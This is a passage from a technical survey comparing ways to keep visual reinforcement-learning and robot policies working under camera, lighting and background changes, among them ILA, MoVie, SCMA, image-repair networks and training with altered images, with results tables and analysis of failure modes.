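The discriminator's updates increase J_adv, and the encoder's updates decrease it. With the dynamics loss added, the full objective is

min over π_e of [ max over *D* of J_adv + L_dyn ]

Generative adversarial networks learn to produce realistic images in the same way, with an image generator in place of the encoder. If *D* can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the highest possible J_adv is 1 plus the earth mover's distance between the two sets of features. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other set. No step requires pairs of images that show the same state in both environments.

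The whole procedure is:

```
in the training environment:
    take random actions and store (z, a, z'), where z = πe(o)

before adapting:
    train C_fwd and C_inv on the store, then freeze them

in the test environment:
    take random actions and collect (o, a, o')
    repeat:
        5 times: update D to score stored z above πe(o)
        once:    update πe to lower J_adv + L_dyn

run the task with the adapted πe and the original πa
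```

Matching can correct the error in the cart example, where a rise in brightness increased every feature by 1 without changing the inverse dynamics loss. Suppose the encoder also has an adjustable offset *c*, so that *z* = *wo* + *c*. If random actions take the cart to the same positions in both environments, the new features are on average 1 higher than the stored ones. The discriminator learns to classify lower values as stored features, and the encoder's updates reduce *c* from 0 to −1, which removes the error.

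Because the random actions do not depend on the encoder, the offset stays visible in the features. When the cart follows its own policy instead, matching can miss the offset, as in the earlier example.

### Which of ILA's losses helps

Yoneda and colleagues tested ILA on nine DeepMind Control tasks with backgrounds, colours or camera positions at the strongest setting of their modified Distracting Control Suite. To separate the effects of the two losses, they removed each in turn. The policy came from DrQ-v2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that randomly shifts its images during training. The table gives mean returns over the nine tasks, with five seeds each:

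| Type of change | Frozen | Full ILA | Matching only | Dynamics loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from matching the encoder's features to those of training. Removing the dynamics loss changed the mean by at most 13 points, and removing just the forward or inverse part of that loss changed it by at most 25. Adapting with the dynamics loss alone gave worse results than no adaptation under all three changes to the environment. On the running task with new colours, for example, it reduced the return from 193 to 4.

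In the unchanged environment, the same policies averaged about 961. ILA recovered about half of the loss caused by new backgrounds and two fifths of that caused by new colours, but only an eighth of that caused by a moved camera. With a moved camera, the return on swinging up a pole fell from 286 to 234, although the spread between seeds is large enough to explain the drop.

The gain also depends on the policy. With new backgrounds, ILA raised the average return of a SAC policy from 214 to 311, and that of SVEA, a method that trains on strongly altered copies of its images, from 450 to 732. Matching can therefore help even a policy that has already learned to tolerate some visual change. However, Yoneda and colleagues report that performance did not improve steadily with more updates, and leave this as an open problem.

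### Why the dynamics gradients fail far from training

Yoneda and colleagues suspect that the frozen dynamics models received inputs too different from the features they were trained on. The inverse model in the cart example is a formula that holds everywhere, but a neural network trained on features between −5 and 5 could output almost anything at 50. The gradient it passes to the encoder is then unreliable too, so lowering the error there may not bring the feature closer to its correct value.

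This problem affects the discriminator less, because it trains on the new features as well as the stored ones. As the encoder changes, the discriminator keeps learning where the new features are and which direction leads from them to the stored ones.

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a frozen encoder's features before and after changes to irrelevant parts of the image. The mean and variance shifted mostly along the leading principal components, the directions in which the training features vary most. A change of background can therefore alter the policy head's input in much the same way as a change of state. Because the shift is concentrated in a few directions, matching might remove most of it by correcting only those.

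*RARA* (2026) describes a different failure in a vision-language-action policy. The policy's features for five tasks from its training data were well separated, but its features for five tasks in an unfamiliar simulator collapsed into one small region. If successive images also get almost the same features, those features give an inverse model little information about which action came between the images. *RARA* moves the new features towards a relevant region of the original feature space before the policy learns new actions.

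Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, conjectures that the dynamics loss helps only when the two sets of features are already reasonably close. In the ablations, adding it to matching made almost no difference, so they do not show that it helps even then. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the relations between successive features may survive the visual shift, which would leave the dynamics loss little to correct. Its weight may also have been too small to matter. The paper gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in connection with the dynamics loss, compared with 10⁻⁴ for updating the DrQ-v2 encoder. Adding the dynamics loss only after matching has brought the features together could test Yoneda's explanation more directly.

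### ILA compared with PAD and on a real arm

For the comparison with PAD, Yoneda and colleagues trained SAC policies with an inverse-dynamics head, which PAD requires. These policies averaged 835 in the training environment. Under the three strong visual shifts, the mean returns were:

| Type of change | Frozen | PAD | ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
| Colours | 230 | 271 | 402 |
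| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 412 |

ILA's advantage over PAD ranged from 86 points with a moved camera to 146 with new backgrounds. Yoneda and colleagues attribute this to PAD's inverse-dynamics loss, which does not push the new features towards the old ones. Their ablation fits this explanation, but ILA also has a store of training features and a separate period of random exploration, while PAD's designers intended it to start working immediately without either. The comparison is therefore better evidence for ILA as a whole than for its loss.

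ILA's largest gain was on a real UR-5 arm. The policy had learned in simulation to move the gripper to a red disc with small two-dimensional movements, using an image from a camera in front of the table. Yoneda and colleagues collected random movements on the real arm, aligned their features with those from the simulation, and then ran the task. Success rose from 15% to about 90% over 20 episodes. If "about 90%" means 18 successes, two equally good policies would produce a gap this large only about three times in a million.

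The result shows that alignment can make transfer from simulation succeed where it had failed. But it covers only one easy task and one pair of scenes, and an episode counted as a success if the gripper's tip overlapped the disc in the camera image. Yoneda and colleagues report no PAD result on the arm.

### How MoVie uses a frozen forward model

MoVie starts from a policy that already contains a forward model. Its main source of policies is TD-MPC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns an encoder and a forward model *d* and uses them to plan. It predicts the features that would follow from possible actions and chooses actions whose predicted results look good. At deployment, MoVie freezes the forward model, written *d**, and updates the encoder with the loss

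L_view = ‖ *d**(π_e(*o_t*), *a_t*) − π_e(*o_t+1*) ‖

This loss resembles the one used in training, when the forward model could also change to fit the encoder. At test time the forward model is frozen, so the encoder alone has to produce features that fit the dynamics learned in training. Freezing the forward model also guards against the constant solution described earlier.

Yang and colleagues also insert two spatial transformer blocks into the encoder, one before and one after its first convolutional layer. Each block contains a small network that looks at the block's input and outputs six numbers, φ₁₁ to φ₂₃. The block then resamples its input. To fill the position (*x_t*, *y_t*) in its output, it reads the value at (*x_s*, *y_s*), where

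*x_s* = φ₁₁*x_t* + φ₁₂*y_t* + φ₁₃

*y_s* = φ₂₁*x_t* + φ₂₂*y_t* + φ₂₃

With these six numbers, a block can apply any affine transform to the whole image, which means it can shift, rotate, stretch or shear it. In one test, the camera's field of view widens from 45 to 53 degrees, which shrinks everything in the image to about 0.83 of its former size. If the origin is at the centre of the image, setting φ₁₁ and φ₂₂ to 0.83 and the other four numbers to zero enlarges the scene to its original size.

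The effects of moving the camera are harder to undo because near objects shift further in the image than distant ones, and some surfaces disappear while others come into view. No single affine transform can reverse these changes, so the rest of the encoder has to compensate for what the transform leaves uncorrected.

The first block treats each frame in the stack separately, so it can apply a different correction to each when the camera moves between them. The main settings at deployment are:

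| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features | 50 numbers |
| Memory | up to 256 past transitions |
| Batch | 32 transitions drawn at random from memory |
| Updates | 32 per time step |
| Learning rate, transformer blocks | 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate, rest of the encoder | 10⁻⁷ (10⁻⁶ on the xArm tasks) |

On the DeepMind Control tasks, where the agent repeats each action two or four times, this comes to 8,000 or 16,000 updates per episode, compared with about 250 for PAD. But the encoder's learning rate is usually ten thousand times smaller than PAD's, and most of the adaptation can happen in the new blocks. Yang and colleagues say adaptation typically converges within a few episodes, sometimes in less than one. All the test-time training for one seed takes about an hour on a single graphics card.

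A result from a different setting also supports keeping changes to the encoder small. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adapts a robot policy with a small number of demonstrations. When a task required precise alignment, small encoder updates improved success and larger ones reduced it. Updating the network that produces the actions did not help at any learning rate tested.

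### MoVie's results with changed cameras

Yang and colleagues ran tests on 18 simulated tasks. Eleven came from the DeepMind Control Suite, four used an xArm robot arm, and three used Adroit, a model of a human-like hand. They ran each task with all four of their camera changes, using three random seeds.

Two variants help to separate the parts of the method. One keeps the frozen forward model but leaves out the transformer blocks. The other keeps the blocks but replaces the forward model with an inverse dynamics model, which continues to learn along with the encoder, as in PAD. The figures are mean returns for the control tasks and mean success rates for the other two sets:

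| Tasks and camera | Frozen policy | Inverse model, with blocks | Forward model, no blocks | MoVie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, new position | 396 | 379 | 509 | 623 |
| Control, moving | 606 | 502 | 612 | 674 |
| Control, shaking | 442 | 291 | 348 | 558 |
| Control, wider lens | 527 | 542 | 614 | 771 |
| Control, all four | 493 | 427 | 521 | 656 |
| xArm, all four | 28% | 32% | 40% | 52% |
| Adroit, all four | 21% | 21% | 30% | 53% |

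MoVie beat the frozen policy in 63 of the 72 combinations of task and camera, tied in one and did worse in eight. In some of those eight, the frozen policy was already doing well. On the standing task with a shaking camera, for instance, MoVie lowered the return from 835 to 688.

MoVie's gain depends on how closely an affine transform can reverse the change in view. The control policies' average score in the original view was 852. MoVie recovered about 75% of the loss from the wider lens, 50% of the loss from a new camera position, and 28% of the loss from a moving or shaking camera. The differences were larger for the xArm policy, which placed a peg in a box in 80% of attempts in the original view. With MoVie, it succeeded in 63% of attempts when the lens was wider but in only 5% or 6% with the other three cameras.

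A few tasks also account for much of the improvement on the robots. Opening a door contributed about three quarters of the total gain on Adroit, as success rose from almost zero to between 66% and 83%. On this task, each of the four methods has the same score and spread with the new camera as with the moving camera, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

The transformer blocks matter as much as the anchor. On the control tasks, freezing the forward model raised the average by 164 points with the blocks and 28 points without them. With a shaking camera, the version without blocks made performance worse. This makes sense because random camera movement changes the features in ways that the frozen model cannot predict from the action. Correcting each frame can remove some of that movement before it reaches the deeper layers.

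Yang and colleagues did not test MoVie on a real robot. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) trains an encoder on several views before deployment to prepare for camera changes.

### Inverse dynamics and an unfrozen forward model

The inverse-dynamics variant lowered the average score on the control tasks from 493 to 427. The transformer blocks did not cause the drop, since on the task of catching a ball in a cup, inverse dynamics scored 865 with them and 758 without them. The frozen policy scored 876 on that task.

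Yang and colleagues describe the variant as very close to PAD, but they trained their policies with TD-MPC's default settings, which do not include an inverse-dynamics loss. The variant therefore appears to lack the joint training that PAD depends on, so its results may not show that PAD fails when the camera moves. They also compared MoVie with PAD itself on two tasks. On catching, PAD averaged 838 over the four cameras and MoVie 960. On spinning an object, PAD's four scores average 268 (the paper gives the average as 216) and MoVie's average 747. PAD's policy for spinning was already weaker in the original view, with a return of 710 compared with MoVie's 985, so adaptation does not explain the whole gap.

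A cleaner test of the anchor compares MoVie with a version that lets the forward model change along with the encoder. Averages over the four cameras were:

| Task | Frozen policy | Forward model also updated | Forward model frozen (MoVie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 876 | 553 | 960 |
| Spin an object | 385 | 211 | 747 |
| Run | 209 | 411 | 434 |
| Push, xArm | 57% | 53% | 64% |
| Hammer, xArm | 12% | 6% | 32% |

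Updating both networks made the policy perform worse than no adaptation on four of the five tasks. With a shaking camera, the return on spinning fell to 1.5. One would expect these losses if the updates made the encoder and the forward model consistent with each other but produced features that the rest of the policy could no longer use. Yang and colleagues did not measure the features in this test, so they did not confirm this explanation.

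MoVie's success with a frozen forward model seems to conflict with ILA's ablations, in which frozen dynamics models hurt performance when used alone. Even without the transformer blocks, MoVie's frozen forward model raised the control average from 396 to 509 with the camera in a new position, whereas ILA's dynamics loss alone lowered it from 345 to 208. MoVie used a far smaller learning rate for the encoder, which limits the damage from a bad gradient. Its forward model also came from TD-MPC, which trains the model and encoder together on the policy's own experience, while ILA trains its models afterwards on random actions. The camera changes also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

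### What the anchors require

ILA needs access to the training environment after the policy has been trained, or at least features saved when it was trained. The features for a million transitions, each with two vectors of 100 four-byte numbers, take up about 0.8 gigabytes. The test observations have to be stored as images, because their features change whenever the encoder does. The robot must also be able to move at random before it starts work, which may be acceptable for an arm above an empty table but not for a car in traffic.

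MoVie needs no stored data and adapts while the agent performs the task. However, it requires a policy with a forward model, which policies trained with algorithms such as SAC do not have.

ILA also assumes that the agent visits similar states in both environments. If the states differ, matching the features can damage a correct encoder. Suppose the cart's images have not changed, but it now starts further to the right, so its average position is 2 instead of 0. The discriminator detects a difference between the two sets of features, and the encoder learns to remove it by subtracting 2. The cart then stops at 2 instead of at its target.

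MoVie does not compare overall distributions, so a change in starting positions does not cause the same error. But it assumes the physics has stayed the same, so a weaker motor, as in the earlier cart example, would cause it to change the encoder even though the images are correct.

### Errors that fit the anchor

Even with the right data and unchanged physics, an encoder can satisfy an anchor and still give the policy head the wrong features. The cart example again shows how. Suppose its random movements cover positions to the left and right of zero equally, and add a target that is equally likely to be at −3 or 3 and that the policy should reach. An incorrect encoder could distort the cart's position *s* or the target's position *t* in several ways:

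| Error in the features | Does feature matching detect it? | Do frozen dynamics models detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| *s* becomes 0.5*s* | yes | yes |
| *s* becomes *s* + 1 | yes | no |
| *s* becomes −*s* | no | yes |
| *t* becomes −*t* | no | no |

Matching misses the third error because a mirrored set of positions looks the same as the original. The dynamics models detect it because they relate each action to the change in features, and a move to the right now appears as a move to the left. This is a reason to keep ILA's dynamics loss, even though it barely changed the average returns.

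Neither anchor prevents the last error, in which the encoder swaps the target's two positions. The target does not move, so the forward model still predicts its position correctly, and the inverse model can predict the action without the target's position. Random actions do not depend on the target, so the swap leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. But the policy head now sends the cart to the wrong side. Collecting data with the policy instead of random actions would not help, because the cart would still approach the target position given by the encoder, as it did in training.

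These errors are symmetries, which are transformations that leave the structure of a problem unchanged. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a robot that throws a ball with its left hand. In the mirrored state, the mirrored throw is equally good. Such a symmetry changes both the state and the action, so a dynamics loss that uses the robot's real actions can rule it out. The dangerous symmetries for ILA and MoVie leave the actions and their visible effects unchanged but require different behaviour.

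The same problem arose earlier in research on imitation between different robots or viewpoints. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* that several mappings between two environments can preserve both the dynamics and the optimal behaviour for one task. Fewer mappings are likely to work for several tasks at once, so using more tasks makes the right one easier to find. They prove that, under their assumptions, a mapping is valid if it matches the distribution of transitions and leads to optimal behaviour. A deployed agent can check only the first condition, because it has no reward to measure its behaviour by.

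In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) align two agents by comparing the distances between states within each agent's environment. Rotations and reflections preserve those distances, so their method recovers the optimal policy only up to such a transformation. In practice, they run it with different random seeds to find a solution that works.

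ILA and MoVie have an advantage here because they start from a trained encoder and change it gradually. A solution that swaps left and right is probably much further from the starting weights than the correct one. The UR-5 arm reached the real disc in about 90% of episodes, so ILA evidently found a usable solution there. This advantage probably shrinks as the visual shift grows, because the encoder then has to change more.

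Close alignment is also an imperfect guide to success in practice. *BEACON* (2026) trains robot policies on data from two simulated settings with different textures and measures how far apart the features from the two settings remain. On block stacking, the baseline trained to minimise this distance directly had a distance of 0.082, compared with 0.168 for *BEACON*'s own method and 0.534 for ordinary training on both settings. It also had the lowest distance on a mug-tidying task, but it did not have the highest success rate on either task.

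### Matching features state by state

Comparing the features of each state separately would remove the ambiguity. Liu and Cao (2025) prove in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* that a policy performs equally well in two environments with the same physics if, for each state, the encoder produces the same distribution of features in both. The policy head then chooses each action with the same probability in both environments, so the next states also have the same probabilities, and so on through the episode.

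They also derive a limit on the loss when the match is imperfect:

J_test ≤ J_train + α √( 2γ / (1 − γ) × (L_align + σ) )

Here J is the error in imitating an expert, α is the largest possible error on one action, and γ is the discount factor. L_align is the average divergence between the two feature distributions for the same state, and σ is the corresponding divergence between the images. The encoder can reduce L_align but not σ. If the two environments never produce the same image, σ is infinite and the formula gives no useful bound, even when the features match perfectly. Liu and Cao argue that normalising the images can keep σ small, but their calculation assumes a simple linear model of how states produce images.

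Their method gives the discriminator the state as well as the features and adjusts for states that appear more often in one dataset than in the other, so it can learn from a test environment where the vehicle behaved differently than in the training data. In a simulated racing task, the images from the test environment were recorded while a slow, cautious controller was driving, yet the adapted policy could drive at high speed there. The method also performed strongly on a path-following task with only 256 images from the test environment.

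Each of those images came with the true state of the vehicle, and training continued in the original environment with an expert's actions as targets. A robot with only a camera lacks these labels. If it could measure the state of its task reliably, it could often also calculate a reward.

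## Cleaning the image and leaving the policy unchanged

ILA and MoVie correct the features by changing the encoder. Another approach is to correct the image before it reaches the encoder. A separate network turns the unfamiliar image into one that resembles the training environment, and the policy keeps all its trained weights, including the encoder's. People can inspect a cleaned image more easily than a feature vector, and the same network can in principle serve any policy that expects the same kind of image. Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation (SCMA), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains such a network at deployment.

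### How SCMA trains the denoiser

SCMA needs a world model trained on clean scenes. This model estimates the probability of each possible next image, given the images so far and the agent's actions. In the test environment, the agent runs its policy and stores the cluttered images and its actions. A denoising network *m* then learns to turn each cluttered image *o_t* into a cleaned image *x_t* = *m*(*o_t*), while the policy and the world model stay fixed.

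There is no clean version of *o_t* to use as a target, so the denoiser learns from two self-supervised losses and, where rewards are available, a third loss. In simplified form, they are:

L_sc = −Σ log *p*(*x_t* | *x_<t*, *a_<t*)

L_rec = Σ ‖ *n*(*x_t*) − *o_t* ‖²

L_rew = −Σ log *p*(*r_t* | *x_≤t*, *a_<t*)

The self-consistency loss L_sc is low when the world model *p* assigns high probability to the cleaned images, given the earlier cleaned images and the agent's actions. The noisy reconstruction loss L_rec uses a second network, *n*, to reconstruct the cluttered image from the cleaned one. The optional reward loss L_rew is low when the world model can predict the actual rewards from the cleaned images.

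The first two losses prevent each other's trivial solutions. A denoiser that leaves every image unchanged makes reconstruction easy, but the world model assigns the cluttered images low probability. A denoiser that outputs a predictable sequence regardless of what the camera shows may get high probability from the world model, but *n* then can't recover the cluttered image each output came from.

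In probabilistic terms, the two losses correspond to a standard lower bound on the probability of the cluttered images:

log *p*(*o* | *a*) ≥ E[ log *n*(*o* | *x*) ] − KL( *m*(*x* | *o*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *a*) )

Here *o*, *x* and *a* are whole sequences, and KL measures how far the denoiser's output distribution is from the world model's. Raising the bound amounts to searching for how clutter could be added to the world model's clean sequences to produce the images the agent received.

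Zhou and colleagues treat the clutter as a function of the clean image. This fits video backgrounds poorly, because a walking figure can be in the same pose in front of many different video frames, and no network can recover the right frame from a perfectly cleaned image. L_rec therefore somewhat favors a denoiser that leaves traces of the video in its output, and L_sc has to counteract this.

### Which cleaning map the losses find

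Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case where the two distributions match exactly, the denoiser correctly reverses some noise function that would produce the observed distribution of cluttered images. If several noise functions would produce the same distribution, matching the distributions does not determine which one is real, so the denoiser may reverse the wrong one. The paper illustrates this with two observations that can be swapped.

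For example, an arm might have to move its gripper over a red disc that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Under new lighting, the camera produces image A when the disc is on the left and image B when it is on the right. One denoiser turns A into the clean left-hand scene and B into the clean right-hand scene, and another does the reverse. Both output each clean scene half the time, and *n* can recover the original image from either denoiser's output, so L_sc and L_rec are the same for both. But the second denoiser sends the gripper to the wrong side. ILA and MoVie can make the same error in their features.

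Small changes to the scene would remove the ambiguity. If the disc were on the left in 70% of episodes, the swapped denoiser would put it on the right in 70%, and the world model would assign that a lower probability. If the arm had to lift a cube instead, the world model would predict that the cube rises when the gripper closes on it, but the cube would not rise in the swapped images. Reward also resolves the ambiguity, because the world model would predict a reward for reaching the disc in the cleaned image, and the environment would not give one.

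A convolutional network can probably learn to undo a lighting change far more easily than it can learn to move a disc across the image, so a complete swap seems unlikely under mild shifts. However, the theorem does not account for this difference in difficulty.

Translating images between styles has the same problem. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) gives an example where methods that match only distributions turn an upright 7 into a rotated version of a different digit. According to its title, a single alignment between the two domains is enough to identify the right mapping. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on an earlier result that matching several sufficiently different conditional distributions at once also identifies it. SCMA's actions provide some such conditions, but only for what they move. They therefore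 rule out a mirrored arm but not a swapped disc.

### How much the reward contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested SCMA with and without the reward loss. With the whole background replaced by video, the returns were:

| Task | With reward | Without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 722 | 129 |
| Spin an object | 948 | 769 |

SCMA therefore used reward to get its headline results on these backgrounds. Without it, the score on walking fell by 82% to 129. That is not far above the 93 that Hansen and Wang measured for PAD with the same type of background, although PAD adapted a different policy and had much less experience of the test environment. On spinning, SCMA kept 81% of its score without reward, so the self-supervised losses can work well on their own for some tasks.

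The reward trains only the denoiser, so the agent doesn't need it after adaptation, but during adaptation someone has to measure it in the test environment. If rewards are available there, SCMA should also be compared with fine-tuning the policy on the same rewards.

Collecting the data also takes time. At 20 steps per second, a typical rate for a robot arm, SCMA's usual 100,000 steps would take 83 minutes. Its longer runs on the hardest video backgrounds would take over five and a half hours. Neither figure includes the time needed to reset the scene between episodes.

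### Transfer to another policy and to robot recordings

Because the denoiser outputs ordinary images, it can work with a policy that wasn't used to train it. Zhou and colleagues placed a trained denoiser in front of a policy from SGQN, a reinforcement-learning method that uses saliency maps to guide what the features encode. In the test with part of each image masked, the mean return rose from 276 to 519.

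This is good evidence that the denoiser's images are useful in general, not just to one policy. It is also a success in the setting where the theory's assumption of injective clutter is least plausible. However, SCMA's default training includes the reward loss, so this result may also depend on reward.

The real-robot evidence is more limited. Zhou and colleagues used recordings from Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, and measured how accurately a policy predicted the recorded actions. The robot did not carry out the predicted actions, so the test did not measure task success or how errors build up when the policy controls the robot.

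Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, measured both prediction error and task success on a real arm, and the two did not correspond closely. On recorded frames, the policy's joint error rose by 117% under the most severe synthetic low light and by 134% under the most severe motion blur. Yet the policy succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials with low light at 90% of full severity, but in only 3 of 40 with blur at 60%.

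### Repair networks trained in advance

Other methods train the repair network before deployment, using pairs of clean and artificially damaged images. The clean image is the target, so the correct output is unambiguous and training requires no reward. However, the designers have to anticipate the kind of damage.

Fang and colleagues trained a network to repair images with seven kinds of degradation, including rain, blur, noise and low light. A small router examines each frame and selects one of several repair modules. When the network repaired images before passing them to an unchanged vision-language-action policy, success on two placing tasks rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials under artificial blur, and from 0 to 33 of 40 in a physically darkened room with added noise. With clean images, the policy succeeded in all 40 trials with or without the network.

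A network of this kind also has an advantage when conditions change quickly. Fang and colleagues compared theirs with *Focus-Then-Reuse*, a 2025 method that uses a vision-language model and feedback from the test environment to learn which objects to show to a policy trained in simulation. When the type of damage changed about every five steps instead of staying fixed for an episode, the return of *Focus-Then-Reuse* fell from 376 to 316, while that of Fang and colleagues' network rose from 719 to 730. The two methods used different controllers, so the change within each method is more informative than the gap between them.

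Repair can also make a usable image worse. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a restoration network on 48,660 image pairs and tested it with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA. These are some of the success rates:

| Policy and benchmark | Image | Without repair | With repair |
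|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | clean | 90% | 89% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | half covered by black lines | 2% | 87% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | black square in the centre | 65% | 89% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | random noise | 87% | 79% |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | clean | 58% | 47% |

π0.5 could already cope with random noise, and the repair lowered its success rate. SmolVLA lost 11 points even on clean images, which Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues attribute to smaller models being more sensitive to subtle changes introduced by the restoration. They suggest running the network only when it detects damage. The large gains also need some caution, because the training images came from the same simulated tasks as the test. A network that has learned what usually lies in the middle of a scene can fill in a black square there, but it might fill it in wrongly on an unfamiliar table.

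### Restoring the view from a moved camera

Geometry can correct for a moved camera without any training. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing 3D vision model to compare the first image from the moved camera with one reference image from the original position. The model estimates where the camera is now and how far away each pixel is. *HOMEWARD* then places the pixels in three dimensions, projects them into the original view, and fills the gaps from the reference image.

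Doing only this sometimes made the policy worse. The 3D model handled the table and objects reasonably well but tore the thin, moving arm apart. The arm's shape and joint angles are already known, however, so *HOMEWARD* draws its moving parts over the restored scene. Lyu and colleagues tested these steps on two groups of simulated tasks, Goal and Long, with about 400 camera changes each. The success rates for one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, were:

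| Image given to the policy | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Moved camera, uncorrected | 79.7% | 35.3% |
| Restored scene only | 72.8% | 51.3% |
| Restored scene with the whole robot drawn in | 39.0% | 31.0% |
| *HOMEWARD* | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| Restored with the simulator's exact geometry | 90.4% | 76.1% |

Scene restoration alone hurt on Goal, where the policy was still doing well, but helped on Long, where it was mostly failing. A repair therefore has to introduce less error than the unrepaired image would have caused. The third row shows how easily a repair can do more harm than that. Drawing the whole robot included its pedestal, which the tabletop normally hides, so the drawing covered part of the workspace.

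Even the full method reduced the same policy's success under the mildest camera changes, from 93.5% to 87.4%. *HOMEWARD* has a check that passes the original image through when the camera seems not to have moved. The check worked in over 99% of runs with an unmoved camera, but it never triggered when the camera had moved slightly, so it did not prevent that loss. At wide angles, the main limit is error in the estimated camera position, which grew from a median of 2 centimetres to 7.

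*HOMEWARD* needs no reward or practice episodes, but it needs the reference image, the original camera's calibration and a 3D model of the robot. Lyu and colleagues have tested it only in simulation.

### Removing objects from the image

A changed scene may contain extra objects, which a program can erase from the image. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) use a vision-language model to identify objects that are irrelevant to the task. They blur each one in turn and measure how much the policy's planned movement changes. If the average change is at least 2 millimetres, an image-editing model paints the object out. This raised the success rate on a real robot arm by 20 to 40 percentage points. Being selective can matter, since a version that erased every irrelevant object failed in a trial where the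 selective version succeeded.

In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) drop the blurring test and use the instruction to decide what to keep. In simulation, a policy had to put a spoon on a towel among 18 objects that resembled the spoon. Erasing the lookalikes raised success from 43.0% to 77.5%. Success reached only 56.5% when the gaps were filled with a plain average colour instead of a realistic background, so the benefit depends partly on how natural the edited image looks.

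The same method consistently did worse than the unaided policy when the task was to put a carrot on a plate. Song and colleagues suggest that the policy was trained on scenes full of objects, so a moderately cluttered table was closer to its training images than an empty one. Cleaning is meant to make the image resemble the training images, and removing objects may have had the opposite effect here.

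The robot can also hit an erased object, which is still on the table. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) applies the technique to a robot that plans with a world model. The method erases unfamiliar objects before the model predicts future images, then puts them back into those predictions at the correct depth.

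## Adaptation compared with robustness learned in training

A policy that already tolerates a visual shift needs neither updates nor cleaned images. Hansen and colleagues proposed PAD as an alternative to training for this tolerance, which requires people to anticipate what will change. Yoneda and colleagues also expected adaptation to work better because it has to handle only one new scene, rather than every scene the policy might encounter. However, methods for training robust policies have improved since PAD, and on most of the standard tests the frozen policies they produce now outperform adaptation without reward.

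### Training on altered images

The usual way to make a policy robust during training is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Altering every image can make the task too hard to learn. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to push a cube. When they passed the training images through random convolutions, which change colours and textures, the success rate in the unchanged scene fell from 76% to 13%. SODA, SVEA and SGQN reduce this problem by limiting where the altered images enter training.

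In SODA, which Hansen and Wang introduced, the policy learns from ordinary images alone. A separate loss trains the encoder to make the features of an altered image *o*′ predict those of the original *o*:

L = ‖ *h*(*g*(*f*(*o*′))) − *g*_avg(*f*_avg(*o*)) ‖²

Here *f* is the encoder, *g* and *h* are small networks, and *f*_avg and *g*_avg are slowly moving averages of *f* and *g*. SODA scales both vectors to length 1 before comparing them. One of its alterations, random overlay, blends each image equally with a photograph of an unrelated place.

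SVEA, from Hansen, Su and Wang, uses altered images to train the critic *Q*, which predicts future reward:

L = ½ (*Q*(*f*(*o*), *a*) − *q*)² + ½ (*Q*(*f*(*o*′), *a*) − *q*)²

The target *q* is the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. SVEA computes it from unaltered images, so random changes to the images add no noise to it. The policy head also learns from unaltered images and benefits from the altered ones only through the shared encoder. On the pushing task, SVEA succeeded in 72% of attempts in the training scene and 48% over 25 scenes with new cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds. A policy trained with only small random shifts of the image succeeded in 26% of attempts in those new scenes.

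In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) constrain which pixels the critic uses. Their method, SGQN, identifies the pixels that most affect the critic's prediction, then trains the critic to make the same prediction when the other pixels are masked. A second loss trains the encoder so that a decoder can predict which pixels mattered in the original image from the features of an altered version. With the whole background replaced by video, the plain SAC policy scored an average of 126 over five tasks. Adding either loss alone raised this to between 360 and 380, and adding both raised it to 747.

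### What the alterations have to cover

These methods assume that an alteration leaves the correct action unchanged. Recolouring the image is harmless if the table has only one disc, but not if the robot has to choose the red disc over a blue one. Hansen, Su and Wang also assume that the range of alterations is wide enough to overlap with the changes the policy will meet.

The alterations used in training don't have to look like the changes at test time. SODA trained with random overlays averaged 826 on DMControl-GB's strong colour changes, although blending a scene with a photograph looks little like recolouring it. But the choice of alteration can determine whether robustness learned in training beats adaptation. With video in the sky, SODA averaged 810 when trained with overlays and 583 when trained with random convolutions, while PAD averaged 660. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolutions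 cover fewer kinds of change, such as local changes in colour.

The best training method also depends on the test. On a pole swing-up task with hard video backgrounds, Bertoin and colleagues report a score of 544 for SGQN and about 400 for both SVEA and SODA. Fang and colleagues tested the same task with rain, blur, noise and other degradations that changed during the episode, and SVEA scored 649, SODA 615 and SGQN only 354.

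### Scores on the same tests

Zhou and colleagues compared prepared and adapted policies on five DeepMind Control tasks under four kinds of visual shift. The table gives mean returns, with the best frozen policy in each test:

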